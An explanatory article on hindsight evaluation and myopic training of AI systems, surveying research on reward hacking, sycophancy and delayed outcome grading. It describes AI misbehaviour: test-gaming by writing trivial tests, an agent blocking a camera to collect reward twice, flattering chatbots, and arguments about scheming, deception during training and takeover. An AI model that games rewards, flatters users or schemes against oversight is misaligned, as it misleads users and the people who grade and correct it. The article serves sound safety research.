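# Hindsight evaluation of AI outputs: grading after the consequences are known

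## Episodes, horizons and the case for short-sighted AI

Hindsight evaluation is the practice of grading an AI system's output after its consequences have appeared, or after showing the grader a simulation of them. More often, a person or another model grades an answer or a piece of code before anyone has acted on it. That grade depends on what the grader expects to happen, so a flattering or misleading answer can score well because it sounds right. Waiting corrects some of this, but a late grade also depends on events that the AI system may be able to influence. Because of how reinforcement learning works, some safety researchers want to train AI systems whose scores don't depend on such events.

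### Reward, policy and episode

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that repeatedly measures the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action at each temperature. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. The training algorithm then reinforces the actions that led to reward, making them more likely. After many rounds, the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

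An episode is the stretch of interaction whose rewards the algorithm counts together. In chess it might be one game. For chatbots it is usually much shorter, because developers train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the first model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the first model to produce more answers like those that score well. As Lambert points out, a complete episode in RLHF is one prompt and one answer. The score therefore doesn't take into account whether the user took the advice or whether it worked.

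An agent here is a language model that works through a task over many turns, calling tools and responding to the results. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts preference training, where an episode ends after one response, with agent training, where it runs over many steps, with a reward for finishing the task and sometimes smaller rewards for progress. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses only one reward, given when the whole interaction ends, so every tool call is credited or blamed according to the final result.

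### Which rewards reinforce the first step

Number the steps of an episode from 1 to $T$ and write $r_j$ for the reward at step $j$. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours a choice at step $i$ according to the expected value of

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a myopic objective as the same sum with $\gamma = 0$, which leaves only the first term, so $G_i = r_i$.

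A hypothetical coding agent has three steps. In the first, it can either ask the user what the program is for, which slightly annoys the user and earns no reward, or guess and start work.

| First step | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $G_1$ with $\gamma = 0.9$ | $G_1$ with $\gamma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0 | 2 | 10 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Guess | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4.3 | 1 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step is credited with 90 percent of the second reward and 81 percent of the third, so training favours asking. With $\gamma = 0$, only the rewards in the first column count, so training favours guessing.

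The optimization horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards count in this way. It is two for the ordinary agent's first step and zero for the myopic agent's, and values in between are also possible. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version with a hard cutoff, which ignores rewards after a chosen step, whereas a discount gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. If the coding agent's horizon were one, asking would be worth 1.8 and guessing 1.9, so it would still guess.

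### Why anyone would want this

Based on the numbers above, a myopic objective is simply a handicap. The case for it starts with a limitation of the sum $G_1$, which contains no information about *how* the first step raised the third reward. Asking a good question raises that reward, but disabling a check or misleading whoever assigns the final score might raise it too, and ordinary training reinforces those steps just as readily. A myopic objective gives them no reward. Because later events cannot change the system's reward, it gains nothing in training from arranging them.

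The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the argument to AI takeover in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose that no takeover could succeed in less than six months, and that a model aims only at reward within its own episode, which is shorter than that. The model then has no incentive to join a takeover, and it would have an incentive to expose other AI systems planning one if that earned it more reward. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that a myopic agent is more likely to give up power once a task is done than a far-sighted agent, which has reason to keep it.

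*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay co-written by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, treats deception during training as having the same structure, in which an agent gives up reward now for reward later. It proposes a toy test in which pressing a button adds 1 to the reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. The essay favors agents that reliably press the button, since an agent that holds back is already making the kind of trade that deception requires.

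More ordinary failures are called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues classify these failures by the number of steps they need. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward by itself. The standard example is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe and they rate the answer highly. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, each necessary for the high reward.

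Their example of a multi-step hack comes from an experiment in which they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote test cases, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program, whose score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. The hack needs both steps, because easy tests do no harm if the program is good, and good tests catch a bad program. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on thorough tests that the experimenters had held back. With the same scores but a myopic objective, the model received less measured reward and wrote better programs. It had also tried the hack during this training,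 but nothing reinforced the first step. The set-up is artificial, because the experimenters had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, but only the horizon differed between the two kinds of training.

A second experiment varied the horizon more finely. In a small grid world, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box. The world has two boxes, so an agent can block the camera with one, then push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. The fully myopic agent did not learn to do this. As the experimenters lengthened the optimization horizon, the hack became more frequent, and performance on the task also tended to improve.

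A myopic objective does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model could write code at the second step that recognises each test and returns the expected answer from a list. The reward arrives at that same step, so short-sighted training reinforces the hack just as any other training would. Farquhar and colleagues accept this but reply that single-step hacks are often easier to catch, provided that designers keep each step small enough to judge. They call this argument pragmatic, and it does not guarantee detection, because a skilful enough lie can also fit in a single step.

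Developers could instead correct the reward each time a hack appears, but that fixes only the hacks they notice, and agents have many ways to hack a reward unnoticed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool for show and then guess the answer. It attributes such behaviour partly to rewards that depend only on the final state and leave the intermediate steps unconstrained. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists myopic training, in which outcomes beyond a limited horizon never update the model, as a possible safeguard.

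### A myopic objective does not make a myopic thinker

All of this concerns what training reinforces, not what the trained model computes. A model with a myopic objective may still reason about the distant future.

Language models plan ahead even though their initial training objective, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), seems very short-sighted. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active inside the model before it wrote any of the second line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of such planning in 23 open-weight models. The planning may be shallow, though. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that the larger Qwen-3 models it tested select a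 rhyme in advance, but found little sign that they choose the intervening words to lead up to it.

The rhymes are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Carlsmith explains in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, training in the usual architecture also adjusts the computation at each token to help predict later tokens. The objective was therefore never confined to the next token. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, the unit that developers have decided to call an episode, from the incentivized episode, the span over which training actually pushes the model to optimize. The two can differ without anyone intending it. Carlsmith reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent could each day take 1 unit of reward for itself or pass 10 units to the next day's agent, with each day treated as an episode. A basic reinforcement learning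 algorithm learned to take the 1, as expected of a myopic learner. Another algorithm, Q-learning, was also meant to ignore future episodes, but with some settings it learned to pass on the 10 almost 90 percent of the time. Developers therefore have to check whether a training method described as myopic really is.

Even a truly short episode does not fully determine a model's goals. Carlsmith suggests that a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes may learn to want coins within those ten minutes or coins for all time, since both goals can lead to the same score. A myopic objective removes one source of pressure towards long-range scheming, but it cannot rule scheming out.

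An AI system with a short-term objective can still help people reach long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. A system that aims only at approval for its next suggestion could still get them to that goal, if they can recognise a good next step. The system would reason about the whole year because doing so leads to suggestions that people approve of.

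### The email that nobody can grade yet

Much depends on that "if", as an example from the debate over myopic training shows. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a reward of zero, wait for the reply, and reward or penalise the agent at that later step. The sum $G_i$ includes the later reward or penalty, so it counts towards the email without further effort from the overseer. Under a myopic objective, later rewards don't count towards the email, so the overseer has to grade it when it is sent, even though only the reply will show whether it was a good action.

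Designers can soften the problem with non-myopic approval, in which the overseer predicts how useful a step will be and that prediction is added to the reward. But the grade is still a forecast, and only as good as the overseer's judgment. Critics add that a good enough forecast would bring back the old incentives. A forecast can be too high, as when an email reads well but offends its recipient, or too low, as when a move looks like a blunder but wins. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made such a move, its 37th in the second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled the best players watching. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method would struggle to find a move like that, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a naive version might yield agents incapable of long-term planning. Companies want agents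 that can do such planning, so this limitation also makes myopic training less attractive commercially.

Chatbots trained with RLHF have the same problem on a smaller scale. Raters score advice about a lease or a medicine when they read it, before its consequences are known, so they can judge only how good it seems.

The obvious remedy is to wait for the reply before grading the email, so that the overseer knows what the email did. But the email helped to cause the reply, so an agent trained on such grades might learn to write whatever draws a pleasing reply. Can a later grade remove the blind spot without also removing the protection that made people want short-sighted objectives?

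## What counts as hindsight evaluation

An evaluation counts as hindsight evaluation if the output's grade depends on information about events that happened after the model finished the output and stopped acting on it. Grading itself is not such an event, and the date of the grade does not matter. For example, Farquhar and colleagues would let an overseer spend an entire research project deciding how useful a step will be, provided that nobody looks at what the step led to. The overseer could give that grade months later and it would still be an immediate grade, because it is based on expectations.

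A grade is a hindsight grade if it could have been different had later events gone differently, with the output and every fact that already held when the model finished it unchanged. This test settles most doubtful cases.

### An invented example: the heat pump

In an invented example, a household asks a chatbot whether to replace its gas boiler with a heat pump. A frank reply warns that the house is draughty and needs insulation first, and that savings will be small for some years. A rosy reply promises a warm house and much lower bills. The household grades each reply after reading it, and again after living with the consequences for a year.

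| Reply | Grade at once | Grade after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Rosy | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Suppose that the training algorithm compares each reply's grade with the average of the two, reinforcing whatever is above average. At once, the average is 0.75, so training reinforces the rosy reply by 0.15 and discourages the frank one by the same amount. After a year the average is 0.05. The frank reply is now 0.45 above it and the rosy reply 0.45 below, so the direction of training reverses and the push is three times as strong. The frank reply's own grade also fell a little. Hindsight doesn't have to be kind to honest advice, as long as it ranks the replies correctly. (A third reply, which raised the later grade by steering the household rather than informing it, would be a harder test.)

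Developers rarely collect data on longer-term outcomes. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, points out that such outcomes are hard to turn into a training signal, while preference labels from a single session are cheap.

### Where the information comes from

To get the second column, a developer could wait for the household's winter bills, which would be observed hindsight. The developer could instead use a world model, which generates what would probably happen next, to write an account of the year for the grader. This is simulated hindsight, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation).

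A third option is to predict specific later events without generating everything that happens after the reply. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, do this for Ash, a mental health chatbot. Their value model, trained on the recorded behaviour of real users, takes a conversation and a candidate reply and estimates the probability of each of 39 later behaviours, such as the user gaining an insight, complaining, or coming back within a certain number of days. The reply's score is a weighted sum of these estimates, calculated before any user has seen the reply.

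Predicting consequences with a value model only just fits the definition. The next user's behavior cannot change a score that already exists, but the model would have scored the new reply differently if earlier users had behaved differently. An overseer's unaided forecast does not depend on recorded consequences in this way, so it remains an immediate grade.

Looking further ahead doesn't guarantee a better grade either. In simulated conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95 percent of the full mixture's gain in predicted retention. Users also wrote shorter messages to policies trained towards such signals, which the researchers interpreted as people disclosing less. A chatbot can flatter people into returning, so the developer still has to choose which later events matter.

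### Who acts before the grade

After reading the reply, the household picks an installer and sets the thermostat, so the grade a year later reflects the household's decisions as well as the advice. Liang and colleagues include these decisions in their definition of a user's utility. It is a discounted sum of rewards much like $G_i$, but it starts when the conversation ends, and the user takes every action in it. In a simulation, another model can play the user. Sometimes nobody involved needs to act. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a language model to forecast public events and grade each forecast by how the event turns out.

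A grade usually falls outside the definition if the same model keeps acting between the output and the grade. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put agents in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler. An agent places orders every morning for 90 days, and the simulator grades it once, at the end, on the change in the value of the business. The first morning's orders affect later stock and cash, but the agent's later decisions can make up for a bad first order or waste a good one. The grade therefore covers all 90 days of decisions, and training on it would be ordinary long-horizon training.

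One item in those accounts does cover effects after the agent's last action. If missed deliveries have led customers to order less, the simulator deducts a 28-day reserve for the lost demand. Without this deduction, an agent could look profitable by neglecting customers just before the simulation ends.

However, an agent can keep running without acting further on a particular output. In *ReLiveGym*, by Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), agents watch weeks of replayed news and market data. One task is to issue an alert before the price moves in a prediction market, where people trade on whether an event will happen. Later prices show within hours whether the alert was right. The agent is still running by then, but it can't change the recorded prices, so grading the alert counts as hindsight evaluation.

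### What the grade is for

Turtel and colleagues use their grades to update the model. Jin and colleagues also use grades to choose between agents. They start three agents at once, accept each day's alerts only from the agent with the best record so far, and drop weaker agents on days 2 and 7 to save money. In another version, they put the settled outcomes into the agent's context, which can change its behaviour without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

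A grade may also be used only for reporting. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes how to diagnose, after deployment, why a medical AI system was or was not useful. A report has no effect on the model until somebody acts on it, whereas choosing the best of three agents already favours whatever behaviour scored well.

One project can combine several of these choices. Zhu and colleagues used predictions to train their chatbot and used simulated conversations to screen candidate versions. They then ran a live A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, and found that people returned more often to the new version.

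### Grading horizon and optimization horizon

The grading horizon is the time from an output to the last event that can change its grade. For the heat-pump reply with the later grade, it is a year. The optimization horizon counts only the model's own later steps. It is zero here because the chatbot answers only once.

The formula for ordinary reinforcement learning hides this difference. An episode with one answer has $T = 1$, so the sum reduces to $G_1 = r_1$ whatever the discount factor. The year is inside the reward:

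$$r_1 = f(\text{reply},\ \text{events up to time } h),$$

where $h$ is the grading horizon. Setting $\gamma$ to zero changes nothing here, because there are no later rewards to remove, and $h$ stays at a year. A developer could truthfully describe the discount factor as zero and still be training the chatbot on distant consequences. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need a second condition besides short-sighted optimization, namely that the overseer's approval must not depend on observing what the action led to.

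| Output | Last event that can change the grade | Grading horizon | Optimization horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-pump reply, graded on reading | None | 0 | 0 |
| Heat-pump reply, graded after a year | The year's last bill | 1 year | 0 |
| A forecast in Turtel and colleagues | The event that settles it | Days to several weeks | 0 |
| First morning's orders in Bansal and colleagues, if used for training | The close of the last day | 90 days | Every later step in the quarter |

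A developer doesn't always have to wait long to grade over a long horizon. Turtel and colleagues trained on events that had already happened, so they could compute the reward immediately. They hid everything published after each forecast's date from the model. The horizon was still days or weeks, because the grade depended on what happened in that time.

### Methods with similar names

In reinforcement learning, the word "hindsight" is best known for a different idea. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) imagine someone learning hockey whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss. Their method replays the same shot as if the net had been further to the right, so that it counts as a success. They tested it on a puzzle in which an agent changes a row of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, to match a target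 row. The ordinary algorithm solved rows of up to 13 digits, and with their method it solved rows of up to 50.

In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) adapts this to language-model agents. For example, an agent searches seven suppliers for one below a price cap and finds one just above it. The agent fails the task but compares the suppliers correctly. One model then writes a new request that the agent's work does satisfy, a second model checks the match, and the new request and the work become training data. *Spinning Straw into Gold* describes a similar method that labels each attempt with all the goals it achieved. On a set of simulated household tasks, this method used a quarter of the available demonstrations and beat methods trained on all of them.

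All three methods keep the attempt and change its goal. They use what happened during the attempt but don't assess whether it served the person who made the original request. In the heat pump example, relabelling might treat the rosy reply as a good answer to a request for an advertisement, but this wouldn't improve the advice the household received.

Chain of Hindsight doesn't use later events either. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) takes answers that people have already compared and joins them into one text, with the worse answer labelled "Bad" and the better one "Good". After training on such texts, the model produces better answers when prompted with "Good". The labels come from ordinary ratings, but they could also come from grades given after the consequences are known. The rosy reply would be labelled "Good" under the household's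 first grades and "Bad" under the grades from a year later.

Process supervision concerns how much of an output each grade covers. It gives feedback on each step, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. These labels are immediate grades, because a step in a proof is valid or invalid whatever happens next.

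Process supervision and hindsight evaluation can overlap. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) grade a step by having another model complete the solution from that point eight times. In the version they used for training, the step counts as good if at least one completion reaches the right answer. This is process supervision, but it also simulates hindsight, since different completions could have produced a different label.

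A newer family of methods is harder to place. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely a model was to write each token of its answer with how likely it would have been had it already seen the user's next message. The training signal for token $y_i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

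where $\pi$ is the model's probability, $x$ the conversation so far, $o$ the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ the earlier tokens of the answer. Training reinforces tokens that the next message makes more likely. In one of their examples, a user asks for only yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, so training discourages the extra words. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies a similar method to agents, with a teacher that reassesses each action in light of the feedback that came back.

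This is hindsight evaluation only if the message reports something that happened after the answer was given. A message saying that the installer has found the radiators too small would qualify, but the complaint about the full sentence does not, because anyone could have seen the mistake in the answer itself. Even then, the grading horizon is only one message long, and a household that has just read the overly optimistic reply will probably write back to say thank you.

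### Three hard cases

Grading a program written by a model is hindsight evaluation if the grade depends partly on whether the program crashed after customers started using it. Running tests on the program right after the model writes it doesn't count, because the tests are part of the grading and the program's behaviour on fixed inputs was already determined when the model finished writing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of test-based grading an outcome reward, meaning that a verifier checks the final answer.

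The same distinction applies to feedback on deployed agents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists realistic kinds of feedback after a task, such as a customer confirming that a problem is resolved or a reviewer signing off on the work. The customer's confirmation depends on what happened after the task, but the reviewer's approval may depend only on the work.

A purchase rated after delivery seems to be the clearest case, but only buyers find out how the product turned out. In a shopping study by Liang and colleagues, participants talked to a chatbot, decided whether to buy a product and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again. For a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5. People who had bought nothing learned nothing new, so their second rating was still an immediate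 grade, despite coming later. Similarly, a household that decides against a heat pump because of the frank reply won't find out how the pump would have performed.

The last case is an incident review that changes next year's training data. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis. In a retrospective review, reviewers would check whether the alerts added anything to what clinicians already did and whether failures were concentrated in particular settings. Such a review is hindsight evaluation done for reporting.

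Suppose a developer reviews a chatbot's advice in the same way, then removes the kind of answer that caused trouble from the next model's training data. No algorithm rewarded or penalized the original answers, and the model that wrote them may no longer be in use. The next model still learns from their consequences, with a grading horizon of a year or more, even if every reward in its own training is immediate. A developer who wants to keep real outcomes out of training therefore has to check how people select the data as well as how they compute the reward.

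## Waiting for real consequences: what it reveals and what it costs

The heat-pump household is fictional, but since 2025 several research groups have followed real people for days or weeks after they talked to chatbots. The groups wanted to measure effects on people, not to train models, but their results still indicate what graders could detect later that they would miss right after a conversation.

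### First impressions and later reports

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In it, 2,302 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95 percent answered a second survey two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, against 59.5 percent in the control group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. Right after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the group that had discussed problems than in the control group. By the second survey the two groups no longer differed, so discussing a problem had not improved well-being more than talking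 about hobbies.

Early and late judgements differ more sharply when a chatbot is sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in the United States. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, others with a neutral one or one that challenged them, and a fourth group used no chatbot. After each session, people rated the agreeable chatbot as more helpful than the others. But over the three weeks, its users reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one. Choosing a chatbot by its session ratings would therefore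 have favoured the one whose users were slightly less satisfied with their social contacts. The difference is small, however, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a model encouraged friendship with its users, then had each of 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the more distant ones. By the twentieth session, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the versions and stayed stable all month, so an immediate grade of helpfulness would have done just as well.

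Evaluators can also detect some of the damage without waiting. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) covered the work when it appeared in *Science*. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated its answers 9 percent higher than the other group did, but were 10 percent less willing to repair the conflict. The researchers asked both questions straight after the conversation. A developer could learn something about consequences by also asking users what they intend to do, though people may not act on their intentions.

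Ordinary product feedback has the same weakness as session ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", but a thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not reflect that regret.

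### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained a GPT-4o update partly on such feedback and had to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on April 25 and included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

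Before release, offline tests gave favourable results, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released it. After monitoring the released model for two days, the company changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

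The episode is a weaker argument for long delays than that promise implies. Two days of real use exposed the problem, and OpenAI also concedes that its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, which would have required no delay.

OpenAI has since begun to measure later outcomes in education. Its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams with or without a tutoring mode in ChatGPT. Students with access to it scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics, but the company could not detect a difference between the groups in neuroscience. A larger study follows nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months. OpenAI intends to use such measurements to improve its models.

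### Luck

One outcome is a poor sign of whether a piece of advice was good. Suppose 55 percent of households are satisfied a year after receiving one style of advice, and 50 percent are satisfied a year after receiving another. If one household is picked at random from each group, only the household that received the better style will be satisfied 27.5 percent of the time, and only the household that received the worse style will be satisfied 22.5 percent of the time. The other 50 percent of the time, both households will be satisfied or neither will.

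To tell the styles apart reliably, a developer needs this many outcomes for each:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.50 \times 0.50\right]}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560 .$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent if the styles are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements take many more outcomes to detect. A ten-point difference would take about 380 outcomes per style and a 2.5-point difference more than 6,000.

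Trials that measure real consequences are often far smaller. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot that 81 of 87 participants finished. With 81 people split into two equal groups, a trial could reliably detect a difference in success rate only if it were about 30 percentage points or more.

A training algorithm can use the grades without first determining which style is better. It adds up many small adjustments, and in this example the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones by 27.5 to 22.5. But it needs a great many grades, and with this delay each one takes a year to arrive.

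### Staleness

If a developer updates its model every week and waits 90 days to grade each answer, each grade applies to a model about 13 versions behind the current one. The grade is still accurate for the old answer, but the current model may no longer write answers like it, and any faults introduced since then do not yet appear in the grades.

Training algorithms can partly correct for this by weighting an old answer according to how much more or less likely the current model is to write it than the old model was. With long answers, these weights become extreme. If the current model gives each of 200 tokens 1.02 times the probability the old one did, the weight for the whole answer is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52. A few old answers can then dominate an update, which makes the problem of luck worse.

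Weekly updates are an assumption, and waiting is less of a problem if updates are less frequent. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so a grade given after 90 days would usually have applied to the previous version or the one before it. Research takes longer than 90 days. Luettgau and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and published their results in November 2025. A year later, Bansal and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra.

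People also keep using the model while the developer waits. If OpenAI had waited for 90-day outcomes before acting on GPT-4o, the model would have kept flattering users for three more months.

### Missing outcomes and mixed causes

Many outcomes never reach the developer. *Living with AI Companions*, a 2026 study, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and invited them back about a year later, but only 439 (37.1 percent) returned. If 60 percent of those who returned had reported a good outcome, the true figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 22 percent, if everyone who stayed away did badly, to 85 percent, if they all did well. The study applied a statistical correction for dropout, but any such correction depends on assumptions about people whose outcomes are unknown.

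Shorter delays seem to lose fewer people. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 95 percent of participants returned after two to three weeks. Even a full set of records can omit relevant events. In the simulated wholesale business of Bansal and colleagues, the sales data don't record customers who find an empty shelf, so an agent that orders too little broccoli can mistake its own shortage for weak demand.

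Observed outcomes usually have several causes. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who followed the chatbot's advice about their problems gained more well-being than people who ignored it. This difference doesn't show that the advice itself was good, because people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies gained at least as much. Acting on any suggestion may help, or people who are ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better later. The researchers could not assign people to follow advice, so they could not separate these explanations.

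Google DeepMind researchers faced a similar problem when they tested whether personalised chatbots change how people relate to AI. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Without the group that used an ordinary chatbot, the researchers might have credited personalisation with changes that came from five days of conversation.

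Random assignment also helps developers. If chance decides which answer a user receives, a cold winter or a careless installer affects both kinds of answer equally on average, so it adds only random noise, which more data reduces. More data won't remove the distortion that arises when users choose their own chatbot or only satisfied users report back.

### Stand-in measures

A developer who can't wait for the real outcome may use an early sign of it. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI treats daily, weekly or monthly return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. They may be, but people also return for other reasons. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the sycophantic model. Kirk and colleagues found that, over a month of use, people grew sadder about parting from their chatbot. This sadness rose most steeply with the friendlier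 versions, even as those versions became less engaging. The four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological or social health.

A stand-in for the real outcome can fail even when it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. In early experiments, Bansal and colleagues trained an agent on a daily score for restocking individual items. The score rose but the 90-day profit fell, because delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash meant that each day's orders affected the next day's.

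The only way to check a stand-in for real outcomes is to wait for some of those outcomes and compare. The check has to be repeated, because a measure such as return visits might track usefulness well among today's models but stop doing so once training has led to other ways of bringing people back.

### Graders who know how it ended

Someone still has to turn an outcome into a grade, and knowing how events turned out changes how people judge what came before. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told some readers that one of these endings had happened. They rated that ending as more likely, given the account, than readers who weren't told an ending did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

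Outcome bias affects judgements of the decision itself. In a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants read about a physician who recommended heart surgery knowing that 8 percent of patients die from it. They rated the decision as worse when the patient died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists later experiments with similar results for gambles and business decisions, and a study of how people rate football players.

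AI judges don't simply inherit these faults. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave language models 90 everyday situations and asked how likely certain outcomes were. When Jhang revealed an outcome and told the models to set it aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (tested at two settings) gave slightly lower probabilities than they had without the outcome, which is the reverse of hindsight bias. Removing the instruction to set the outcome aside raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points and those of Gemini at its higher setting by 0.9 points, so the instruction seems worth including in a grading prompt. However, the situations came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, and estimating a probability is easier than grading advice.

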